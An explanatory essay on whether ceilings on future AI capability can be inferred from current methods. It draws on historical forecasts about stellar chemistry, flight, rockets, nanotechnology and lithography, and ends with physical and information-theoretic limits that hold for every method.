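# Can the limits of future AI be judged from the methods known today?

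## What it means to set a limit on future AI

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often set a limit by naming a task that machines will never manage or will not manage for decades. Forecasters often base such a limit on what current methods achieve and where they fail. A method here is a design for an AI system, a procedure for training it, or a way of using it after training. Whether this inference is sound is a general question about forecasting science and technology, and one much-quoted example comes from astronomy.

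### The chemistry of the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte, in *Cours de philosophie positive*, tried to define what people could ever learn about the stars. People can perceive the stars only by sight, so he excluded every inquiry that could not be reduced to visual observation. He thought people could determine the stars' shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but "could never by any means study their chemical composition". He also ruled out learning their average temperatures.

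In the same chapter, Comte warned that anyone who tries to fix the limits of knowledge in detail will almost inevitably put them too near or too far. He offered a rule for sorting questions. Under this rule, a question that depends only on visual observation is answerable sooner or later, and a question that plainly needs another kind of investigation is out of reach. Where neither is clear, one should suspend judgement until knowledge advances. He also correctly predicted that astronomers would soon measure the distances to several stars. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010), a history of how astronomers came to analyse starlight, dates the first published measurement to 1838.

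The limit set on knowing the chemistry of the stars held up less well. A spectroscope spreads light into its colours. Sodium in a flame gives bright lines at fixed places in the spectrum, and sunlight has dark lines at the same places. In 1859 the German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff inferred from this match that the Sun contains sodium. A year later, in *Chemical Analysis by Observation of Spectra*, he and Robert Bunsen presented a general method of chemical analysis based on such lines and described it as solving "hitherto inaccessible problems". By 1864 William Huggins and William Miller in London had described the spectra of some 50 stars. They reported nine elements in Aldebaran, though they had misidentified the lines for four of them.

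Comte's statement was true as a report on the methods of 1835, when nobody could determine a star's composition from its light. Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book on the hazards of prediction, treats him as a forecaster who put the available facts together correctly while the vital facts were still undiscovered. Judging by Hearnshaw's history, this is a little too generous, because some ingredients of the next method were already in print. Joseph Fraunhofer had published studies of the lines in the spectra of the Sun and a few bright stars, and had shown that the spectra of Sirius and Betelgeuse differ. John Herschel and William Henry Fox Talbot had examined the spectra of flames. Comte had apparently read none of this work.

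Spectroscopy is consistent with Comte's premise that astronomers depend on sight, because a spectroscope is an instrument for looking. His mistake was about what sight can reveal. By his own rule, he should have counted the chemistry of the stars among the answerable questions, or at least suspended judgement.

### Three statements about methods

Comte went from "nobody has a way of doing this" to "nobody will ever have one". A third claim, that nobody will have one by a given year, is stronger than the first and weaker than the second. Discussions of AI often confuse the three, but sets make the differences clear. Let *K* be the set of known methods, meaning those that someone has described by the time of the forecast, whether or not anyone has tried them at scale. Let *A*(*T*) be the set of methods available by year *T*, and let *M* be the set of all possible methods. If no method is lost,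 then *K* ⊆ *A*(*T*) ⊆ *M*, because the methods known now will still be available in year *T*, and any method available then must be possible. Let *X* be some capability, such as running a factory for a year without human help.

- **No known method does *X*.** No member of *K* yields an AI system that can run the factory.
- **No method available by year *T* will do *X*.** No member of *A*(2040), say, yields such a system.
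- **No method can do *X*.** No member of *M* does, so no AI system will ever run the factory alone.

Because the sets nest, a statement about *M* implies the matching statement about *A*(*T*), which in turn implies the one about *K*, but the reverse implications do not hold. If *X* is "find out what elements a star contains", the statement about *K* was true in 1835, and the statement about *A*(*T*) was true for *T* = 1850 but false for *T* = 1864. The statement about *M* was false throughout, even when nobody could have shown that it was false.

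To draw a conclusion about *A*(*T*) from an inspection of *K*, a forecaster therefore also needs the premise that none of the methods people will add between now and *T* does *X*. The inspection does not supply that premise, so the argument from known methods is only as good as the other support for the premise. A conclusion about *M* needs still more support, such as a mathematical proof or a law of physics that covers every method.

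What an AI method achieves depends on how much computing power, data and money people put behind it, so "no known method does *X*" is ambiguous. It may mean that no known method has done *X* with the resources spent so far, which anyone can check. It may also mean that no known method would do *X* with any resources that someone could assemble by 2040. The second claim is a forecast, and it can turn out false even if nobody invents a new method.

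### Ceilings, floors and dates

A *ceiling* is a claim that AI will not exceed some capability, or will not exceed it before a given date. A *floor* is a claim that AI can reach at least some capability, or will reach it by a given date. The factory example gives one of each kind:

| | Claim about capability alone | Claim with a date |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | No AI system will ever run a factory for a year without human help. | No AI system will do so before 2040. |
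| Floor | An AI system that does so is possible. | Some AI system will do so by 2035. |

Ceilings and floors require different evidence. A ceiling says that no method in a set can do *X*, so a single success refutes it, and that success could come from a new invention. A floor says that at least one method can do *X*. If a known method already does, the floor is established, and later inventions cannot undo it.

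Clarke stated a similar asymmetry as a law: a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling it impossible. The law has little support as a claim about how often such scientists are right. Clarke argued from a handful of famous failures, and claims of impossibility that held up seldom become famous.

Floors with dates fail instead because obstacles turn up. Clarke's own chapter gives the example of Charles Babbage, who worked out the principles of an automatic computing machine in the early nineteenth century and spent much of his life and fortune trying to build one. He was right that such a machine was possible, but the precision engineering that its gears required did not yet exist, and fast automatic calculation had to wait for the electronics of the 1940s. Anyone who had accepted his reasoning and promised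 a working machine by 1850 would have been wrong about the date by about a century. A dozen years after Babbage's death, his biographer made the opposite mistake, writing that the engine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever.

The study of stars provides an example of both errors. After Kirchhoff and Huggins detected elements in the Sun and stars, measuring how much of each element a star contains took far longer than detecting them had. According to Hearnshaw, astronomers first needed a theory of the atom, a theory of how hot gases lose electrons, laboratory measurements of line strengths, and better instruments. Cecilia Payne estimated the relative amounts of 18 elements in 1925, and full analyses of individual stars came in the 1940s, about a century after Comte wrote. Comte's "never" was wrong within three decades, but he would have been right to predict that no star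 would be given a full quantitative analysis before 1900.

### Terms for measuring progress in AI

Claims about what AI will do by a given date depend on some measure of how fast the field is moving, and AI forecasters mostly use four related terms for this. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs the network on data repeatedly, adjusting the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. The resulting program is called the model.

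*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) thus takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

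A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or its training compute. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, measure the error of each, and fit a curve. A simple version is

*L* = *E* + *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ

where *L* is the model's error in predicting text it has not seen, *C* is training compute, and *E*, *a* and *b* are constants that come from the fit. Suppose *b* is 0.05. Then ten times as much compute multiplies the part of the error above *E* by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, a reduction of roughly 11%. The same again requires another factor of ten. *E* is the error that remains in the formula however large *C* becomes.

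The constants in such a curve are specific to the method that produced the data, so a different architecture or training procedure may follow a different curve and have a different ceiling. The formula also predicts average error on text, which is not enough to predict whether a system can run a factory.

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one year's best recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a recipe from three years later needs 10²³, algorithmic progress over those years is a factor of ten. *Effective compute* is the actual compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer recipe has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP relative to the older recipe. The older recipe would have needed about that much compute to do as well, provided that the tenfold gain also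 holds at the larger scale.

Effective compute puts new ideas and bigger computers on one scale, so a forecaster can extrapolate a single trend. But the conversion works only where the old method would eventually have reached the same performance with enough compute. If no amount of compute would let the old method do what the new one does, no finite multiplier expresses the difference. Similarly, Comte's contemporaries could have built telescopes a thousand times better at measuring positions and still not learned whether stars contain sodium.

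### The Asilomar principle on upper limits

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and others from universities and industry to Asilomar, California, to agree on principles for the development of AI. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute's account of the meeting, reports that the final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. One of them, "Capability Caution", states that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". The text of ACR 96, a 2023 California Legislature resolution, reproduces this principle as number 19.

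A government that is sure AI will stay below some level has no reason to prepare for anything above it. If that confidence comes only from a survey of known methods, the government has taken on Comte's risk without noticing. Following the principle means declining to assert that no method can do *X*, which is different from asserting that some method can. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, an article that gathers researchers' comments on the principle, interprets it to mean that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits for now. That is a stronger position, at least as a description of the world, and the wording of the principle does not require it.

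All the researchers Conn interviewed broadly agreed that one should not assume upper limits, but for different reasons. Stefano Ermon of Stanford urged caution because people a hundred years ago would have had great difficulty imagining the present. This is a reason for modesty about any long-range forecast, whether it claims that AI will reach a certain level or that it can't. Guruduth Banavar of IBM argued more directly. He understood intelligence as the ability to process information and use it to predict the future and adapt to it, and he thought machines could possibly do all of that. He also did not want artificial limits on what AI might become. His IBM colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what AI could do when it works alongside people and adds to their intelligence.

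Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville argued that people working on AI safety should assume AI will become as capable as possible, just as cryptographers design for the worst case. If the assumption is wrong, he said, no harm follows. This is advice about what to prepare for, and someone who thinks the worst case unlikely can still follow it.

Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted the principle because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But it bothered him because he thought it suggested that AI with general abilities beyond the human level was coming very soon. He considered that a distraction from nearer problems, such as job losses or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill. If he was right, preparing for the worst case draws attention away from those problems, a drawback that Yampolskiy's argument leaves out. Weld's complaint is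 weaker as an objection to the principle itself, which doesn't predict that AI will reach any particular level by any particular date. Someone can decline to set any permanent limit on AI and still expect, on other evidence, that it will fall well short of human ability for the next ten years.

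## From "no known method" to "no method"

An argument from known methods to a dated ceiling has three steps:

1. No known method does *X*.
2. The known methods are close to all the methods that will be available by year *T*.
3. Therefore nobody will do *X* by year *T*.

Critics of a technology tend to spend their effort on the first step, explaining why each current method falls short, and they are often right. The conclusion depends mainly on the second step, yet few forecasters defend it and many never state it. Knowing "close to all" of the future methods is also not enough. If engineers today know 99 of the 100 methods that will be available in 2040, the missing one may be the one that does *X*. The argument needs the stronger premise that none of the new methods will do *X*.

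The conclusion that AI will be unable to do *X* by year *T* can be no more certain than the assumption that no new method will do it by then. Someone who is 95% sure that no known method does *X*, and 60% sure that no new one will by *T*, should be about 57% sure of the conclusion (0.95 × 0.60). Even if further study of the known methods raised the first figure to 100%, the conclusion would be only 60% likely.

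### Newcomb on flying machines

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against flying machines on the grounds that weight grows faster than wing area. Doubling a machine's dimensions multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. He reasoned that the first machine to succeed would be the smallest possible one, made by a watchmaker and able to lift nothing heavier than an insect. A machine that carried even one man, he argued, would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

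Unusually, Newcomb also argued for the second step. He observed that people had always dreamed of flying, but the nineteenth century had produced the steamship, the railway, the telegraph and the telephone, which nobody a hundred years earlier would have thought to ask for. He concluded that inventors do not solve the obvious, long-studied problems. He expected the twentieth century to advance "along lines that no one can anticipate", so he accepted that unknown methods were coming but thought they would serve other purposes.

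*Simon Newcomb Quotes*, on Today in Science History, reproduces a sentence from a 1906 book in which Newcomb ruled out a flying machine made from any combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force". Those combinations are a much larger set than the known methods. In 1901 it was roughly true that nobody had described a powered machine that would carry a person, but one could still be built from known parts, because they can be combined in ways nobody has yet described. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with wood, cloth and a petrol engine.

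His scaling argument had a gap of this kind. Lift grows with the square of speed as well as with wing area, so a machine with every dimension doubled can carry its eight times greater weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. It then needs more engine power per kilogram, which better engines could supply.

### One working design is enough

An engineer can support a lower bound on future technological capabilities without building anything, as long as the design relies only on well-tested physics. K. Eric Drexler, best known for proposing factories that assemble products molecule by molecule, named this practice *exploratory engineering*. He describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*.

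Drexler's standard example, reprinted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is orbital flight. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion well, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures with reasonable accuracy. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

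The Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the central calculation in 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached space, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies trends in AI. A rocket's gain in speed depends on the speed of its exhaust, *u*, and on the ratio of its mass with fuel, *m*₀, to its mass without fuel, *m*₁:

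gain in speed = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Orbital speed is roughly 8 km/s. Leaving aside gravity and air resistance, reaching it with an exhaust speed of 4 km/s, which hydrogen and oxygen can provide, requires a mass ratio of e², or about 7. An exhaust speed of 1 km/s, nearer to what gunpowder gives, requires e⁸, or about 3,000. Tsiolkovsky found that liquid fuels would be sufficient but gunpowder would not. His result for liquid fuels was enough to show that spaceflight was possible, but his result for gunpowder did not rule out other solid fuels. In 1961 an American rocket burning only solid fuel of a better kind put a satellite into orbit.

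Drexler's rules for such work make the estimates deliberately cautious. Phoenix quotes them from Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. The rules exclude any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or require a material stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. Drexler's aim is "to describe lower bounds" on the performance of physically possible devices. If someone later finds a stronger material, the real performance will be higher than the estimate, and the lower bound still holds. The same caution cannot secure an upper bound, because anyone setting one would have to assume the best material and the best design that anyone will ever find, and a survey of existing ones does not reveal what those are.

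*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is an attempt to extend Drexler's practice to AI. It cites two earlier examples, Alan Turing's analysis of computing machines in the 1930s and the algorithms that researchers have been writing since the 1980s for quantum computers they could not yet build. The article then derives properties of idealised AI agents from their mathematical definitions. It acknowledges that this stretches Drexler's idea, because the agents might never lead to a useful design.

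Epoch AI proposes imagining a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work, and trying to work out whether they could develop a given technology within a few years. If they could, then a billion much smarter systems could too, however those systems work. The argument allows for unknown methods because it sets only a lower bound on what the smarter systems could do. If the expert-level systems could not develop the technology, we could not conclude anything about whether the smarter ones could.

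A floor of this kind includes no timeline. Epoch AI describes the task as showing a plausible engineering path given enough resources, and distinguishes this from predicting when anyone will follow that path.

### Goals that need every step and goals that need one route

A flaw in one design doesn't necessarily count against the goal, because another design may reach it. In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen contrasts *conjunctive* systems, in which every part has to work, with *disjunctive* goals, which people can reach by any one of several routes. A particular aircraft is conjunctive, since it comes down if its engine or wing fails. Someone who told the Wrights that their machine would never fly like a bird would have been right, but flight is disjunctive, and balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all get people into the air. The Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued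 several ways of making the material for an atomic bomb, expecting trouble with each of them and success with at least one.

Branwen complains that critics find a broken step in one design and treat the goal as impossible. An engineer may be able to replace the step, work around it, or switch to a design that doesn't need it. Designers of virtual-reality headsets, for example, faced the objection that graphics chips could not draw sharp enough images for both eyes in time. One answer is to track where the user is looking and draw only that part of the image sharply.

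Suppose a goal has six possible routes, each with a 15% chance of working by 2040. If the routes are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.85⁶, or 38%, so the chance that at least one works is 62%. A critic could correctly judge that each route will probably fail, yet wrongly conclude that the goal will probably not be reached. A forecaster who thought of only two of the six routes would put the chance of reaching it at 28%.

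The 62% figure depends heavily on the six routes being independent. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 15%, the same as for a single route. Most real cases lie in between. For example, all six routes might need one shared condition, such as a sufficiently light engine, but succeed or fail independently once it holds. The table below keeps each route's overall chance at 15% and varies how much of the risk is shared.

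| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance that each route works if it holds | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 62% |
| 50% | 30% | 44% |
| 20% | 75% | 20% |
| 15% | 100% | 15% |

Advocates of a technology can misuse the same arithmetic. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) repeats an example of Drexler's about a molecular machine with five essential subsystems, such as a motor and a vacuum pump. Each subsystem has ten candidate designs, and each design has an independent 50% chance of working. The probability that all ten candidates for a subsystem fail is only 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, so the chance that all five subsystems have a working candidate is (1 − 0.001)⁵, or 99.5%. But if the same friction or chemistry affects all ten motors, so that they either all work or all fail, and the same is true of the candidates for each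 other subsystem, the chance of a complete machine is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Critics of such machines worried about exactly this, friction and chemistry at that scale, so the 99.5% figure depended more on the assumption of independence than on the number of designs.

The pessimist is right when every method depends on the same step and that step is unlikely to succeed. Branwen gives an example from the design of human genomes. One proposal, iterated embryo selection, would breed many generations in the laboratory by turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. Branwen judged that there is probably only one effective procedure for those conversions, so the proposal fails if biologists cannot make it work. The rival proposal is to synthesise a genome from scratch, and chemists have many ways of joining its units together. Embryo selection was considerably further along, but Branwen bet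 on synthesis because chemists could still try other ways if one failed.

Branwen suggests recognising a bottleneck by asking whether a step has any apparent way round it. This test has the same weakness as the original argument, because there may be a way round that nobody has noticed yet. An argument that covers every possible route is a better reason to believe in a bottleneck. A law of physics or a mathematical proof can supply one, but a conjectured limit in computer science cannot until someone proves it. Newcomb had such an argument, since any heavier-than-air flying machine must generate enough lift to support its own weight, whatever its design. The bottleneck was real, but he misjudged whether engineers could overcome it.

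### The predicted end of optical lithography

Experts in chip-making derived a limit for optical lithography from a correct physical formula and were wrong by a large factor. In this technique, a machine shines light through a patterned template (a mask) onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical (a resist). Smaller patterns make faster circuits. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced the forecasts of the technique's limits, drawing on interviews with more than a hundred people, most of them from the industry.

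The size of the smallest detail that the machine can focus is

resolution = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and *k* is a constant that depends on the optics, the resist and the rest of the process. In the late 1970s experts took *k* to be about 1.0 and thought that the aperture could not go much above 0.167. The machines of the time used light of 436 nanometres (nm), so they could print details of 436 / 0.167, or about 2,600 nm, which is 2.6 microns. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be about 240 nm. This gave a limit of 240 / 0.167, or 1.44 microns. Experts expected machines that used X-rays or beams of electrons to take over before the end of the 1980s.

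The figure of 0.167 came partly from a second formula. A wafer is never perfectly flat or perfectly placed, so the image has to stay sharp over some distance above and below it. This distance, the depth of focus, is 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chip-makers wanted it to be at least three times the resolution. With *k* = 1, that means

0.5 × wavelength / aperture² ≥ 3 × wavelength / aperture

The wavelength cancels, leaving an aperture of at most 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167. Larger lenses looked useless because nobody could keep their finer images in focus.

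Henderson identifies three assumptions behind the figure, and each of them failed:

- **The type of machine.** The dominant machines of the 1970s focused light with mirrors, and it was very hard to raise their aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses, which could go higher, came out in 1978, and by 1980 it was clear that the industry would adopt them.
- **The state of lens-making.** Experts regarded optics as a mature science. Two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, entered the business in the early 1980s and made a series of advances in lens design that took Western rivals years to match.
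- **The needs of the users.** Chip-makers learned to control focus much more tightly, until they could work with a depth of focus about equal to the resolution instead of three times as large. In the inequality above, replacing 3 with 1 raises the permitted aperture to 0.5. With 240 nm light the limit then falls to 0.48 microns.

Better resists and tighter control of production also lowered the constant *k*, to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 or less in research settings. By 1994 production machines were printing lines well under a micron, and experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns. They again expected a replacement, within three or four years.

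Both formulas were correct. The mistake was in the numbers that experts put into them. Those numbers reflected the practice of the day, but people in the industry had come to treat them as facts of nature. In the three-step argument, the first step was a sound calculation about 1970s machines. Experts took the second step without noticing, through the values they used for *k* and the aperture.

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted the next limit in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), where he said he saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 microns. He acknowledged that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but thought that this time the properties of materials would force a change of direction. Lithographers joke that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away, according to *FAB Expectations*, an article from SPIE, a professional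 society for optics. The article reports that by 2008, machines using 193 nm ultraviolet light were printing details of 37 nm, or 0.037 microns, with water between the lens and the wafer to allow a larger aperture.

At 37 nm the industry was close to a firmer limit. For a single exposure, *k* cannot fall below 0.25, whatever the resist. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that the apertures of these water-based systems reach 1.35, so 193 nm light cannot print details much smaller than 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, in one exposure. Chip-makers printed denser patterns by splitting them between two or more masks and exposing each in turn, though the limit on *k* still held for each exposure.

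Extra exposures cost money, and the wavelength did eventually have to change. The latest generations of machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The table compares the 1970s limit with what came later.

| | Wavelength | Aperture | Smallest detail in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines of the late 1970s | 436 nm | 0.167 | 2,600 nm |
| Limit predicted at that time | 240 nm | 0.167 | 1,440 nm |
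| Ultraviolet machines with water, 2008 | 193 nm | up to 1.35 | 37 nm |
| First EUV machines in mass production | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm |
| Newest EUV machines | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm |

The 8 nm figure comes from *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B*, a product page from ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's EUV machines. Intel now uses this newest kind of machine in high-volume production of some of its processors, as ASML announced in July in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Ten of the machines were running at four customers by September, and *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026) argues that adoption now depends less on optics than on whether chip-makers can justify the expense. Moore wrote in 1995 that financial realities would come to control the rate of progress.

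It is debatable whether EUV machines count as the old method or a new one, because their 13.5 nm wavelength is far outside the range that anyone had in mind in 1977. The forecasters were wrong either way, because the industry used ordinary ultraviolet light alone to print details about 39 times smaller than the predicted limit. Tom's Hardware reports that machines using ordinary ultraviolet light still print most of the layers on even the most advanced chips.

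The same experts were too optimistic about the replacements. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Henderson reports that X-ray masks proved surprisingly hard to make and that powerful enough X-ray sources were almost prohibitively expensive. Developers had designed the first X-ray machines for details of 1 to 1.5 microns, but by 1994 a machine had to produce details of about 0.1 microns to displace the optical ones.

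### When a failed search is evidence

IBM's billion dollars bought, among other things, some evidence that X-ray lithography was not a practical method. Newcomb appealed to evidence of the same kind when he called flight "a wonder long sought and never found". If many people have looked for a method and failed, perhaps there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can show how much a failure should count. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a method exists, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it if it does. After the search has failed, the probability that a method exists is

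*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p* is 50%. If the search had a 60% chance of finding the method, failure lowers the probability to 0.20 / 0.70, or 29%. If the search had only a 10% chance, failure lowers it to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%.

The length of a search and the number of people in it matter only through their effect on *d*. Ten independent searches with a 10% chance each would have a 65% chance of finding the method between them, and if all ten failed, the probability that a method exists would fall to 26%. Ten searches that all lack the same necessary tool provide little more evidence than one. For centuries everyone who tried to fly lacked a light engine, so their failures were weak evidence about what someone with one could do.

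Newcomb compared the problem of flight to three problems from ancient geometry, one of which was to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians had failed to solve them for thousands of years. That failure correctly suggested that the problems were impossible, and mathematicians eventually proved that no solution exists under the classical rules, which allow only a ruler and compass. Inventors aren't limited to a fixed set of tools, and the chance of finding a way to fly rose sharply as engines improved.

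A weak search that fails can still support a forecast that AI won't pass some limit by a given date. After the failure of the earlier search, which had a 10% chance of finding a method if one existed, the probability that a method exists is 47%, but a second search of the same strength would have only about a 5% chance of finding it. Someone who expects effort and tools to stay the same can therefore be about 95% confident that the next search will fail too, despite the nearly even chance that a method exists. If better tools raise the second search's chance of finding an existing method to 60%, its probability of success rises to 28%. The forecast therefore depends on how the search will change. In AI it changes quickly because each generation of researchers has far more computing power than the last, so a failure from ten years ago may only show what was out of reach with the computers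 of that time.

### Remembered failures and forgotten ones

The pessimists were wrong about both flight and lithography, and a reader may fairly suspect that these examples were chosen for that reason. Clarke's famous failures prove little because of the same problem. Selection can have a large effect. Suppose experts make 100 claims that something can't be done, and 90 are right. If people remember 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones, they will remember 8 wrong claims and 4 or 5 right ones. Most of the claims they remember will be wrong, even though only 10 of the original 100 were.

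Newcomb's reputation shows how "no known method" turns into "no method". Within a few years of his articles, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened by citing his "demonstration" as an error. Later collections credit him with saying that heavier-than-air flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", and that astronomers were probably nearing the limit of what they could know. The site Today in Science History notes that both quotations circulate without a source, and asks readers for one. Yet in an October 1903 article, which the site also quotes, Newcomb thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would discover natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than any bird.

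Newcomb also recalled a case, which few people now remember, in which the pessimists were right. Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to find out whether exploding dynamite in the sky would bring rain, and people ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd.

Newcomb also knew that critics would answer him with a list of philosophers who had wrongly declared things impossible. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a bad inference. He was right about the logic, and the Wrights' success two years later does not change that. Phoenix, who worked for an organisation that promoted Drexler's molecular factories, comes close to the inference that Newcomb rejected. He argues that if a scientist as great as Lord Kelvin could be wrong about flight, lesser scientists should be very cautious about declaring any technical proposal unworkable. Kelvin's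 mistake is a reason to ask critics for specifics, which Phoenix also does, but it is hardly evidence that molecular factories will work.

A fair list would include technologies that informed people expected but that never arrived. Moore gives an example from his own 1975 forecast of how many components would fit on a chip. He knew that Intel was almost ready to announce a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, and was developing a larger one, so he predicted that the number would keep doubling every year for about five more years. Engineers then discovered that stray particles from the packaging material were erasing stored data, and that charge-coupled devices were especially vulnerable. The chips never reached the market, and growth slowed at once. Moore remarked that he would have done better to trust his calculation and ignore what he knew about the coming products.

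Molecular factories are a larger example. Drexler published the detailed case for them in 1992. In the mid-2000s the physicist Richard Jones assessed it on the blog Soft Machines, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He found no obvious errors and no broken physical laws. But many vital components were still "black boxes", and he expected surface forces and the constant jostling of molecules to cause far more trouble than the proponents allowed. He quoted a forecast from Phoenix's organisation that a working fabricator "within a decade is plausible", and called it highly implausible. Jones was right about the date. Two decades later, Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, reported that researchers could pick up and put down single atoms, but that molecular motors of Drexler's kind did not exist, and the assemblers meant to build larger things were even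 further off.

Drexler's floor may still be sound. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to the project, counts only a handful of relevant experiments since 1992 and says that American research money went almost entirely to a different kind of nanotechnology. Because so little work was done, *d* was small. The absence of a factory after thirty years is therefore weak evidence that none is possible, though it does refute the forecast that one would take a decade.

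A claimed limit can also seem correct because people stopped trying to beat it. Henderson points out that if X-ray machines had taken over on schedule in the 1980s, historians would have seen a technology reaching its natural limit, exactly as the formula predicted. Nobody would have built the larger lenses, and the claimed limit of 1.44 microns would have seemed correct. So the record contains correct limits that have been forgotten, as well as accepted limits that nobody tested. To learn how often such claims fail, someone would have to collect all of those made in a given year, before the outcomes were known, and note how hard people kept trying to beat each limit.

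Epoch AI admits that optimistic examples have the same problem. It cites Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, made about 19 years early, as successes of exploratory engineering. But it says that it chose these examples to make its point, and that the record might look far less encouraging if all the failed attempts were visible.

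## Limits that hold for every method

Physics, information theory and mathematics set several limits on every method, including those not yet invented. Most of these limits are far above what present AI systems do, and each leaves open a question that matters for forecasting.

### Energy and distance

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

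*k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics, so it does not depend on what the computer is made of.

An operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one discards about 16 bits, so by Landauer's limit it must use at least 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. Each operation therefore uses about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, roughly 10 million times the minimum. A data centre that supplied one gigawatt to B200 chips running at full speed would take about 45 minutes to complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 0.3 milliseconds if each operation used only the minimum energy.

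Even this limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping its intermediate results and later running the steps backwards to clear them. No one has built a competitive machine that works this way.

Limits on particular technologies are much nearer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that chips made with today's kind of transistor could become at most about 200 times more energy-efficient than those of 2023. A different kind of switch could exceed that limit.

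An energy limit also does not determine how many operations a task requires. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so thermodynamics evidently permits human-level ability at that power.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can exchange results. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. It crosses a data centre one kilometre wide in 3.3 microseconds, whereas one step of a large training run typically takes seconds, so the delay is around a millionth of the step. A signal between opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, which matters more for training one model across several continents. The limit applies to steps that must follow one another, not to how much work a machine does in parallel. It gives brains little advantage over machines, because even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals about 3 million times more slowly than light.

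### The information in the data

However clever a method is, it cannot extract information that its data do not contain. Information theorists call the precise version the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be a fact about the world, *Y* the data, and *Z* anything computed from the data alone. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

where *I* measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another.

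Suppose someone picks, with equal probability, either a fair coin or one that lands heads 51% of the time, and an observer has to say which coin it is after watching some flips. After 100 flips, the best possible rule is correct about 54% of the time, and even a superhuman intelligence could not do better. The best rule's accuracy rises to 84% after 10,000 flips and about 99.9% after 100,000.

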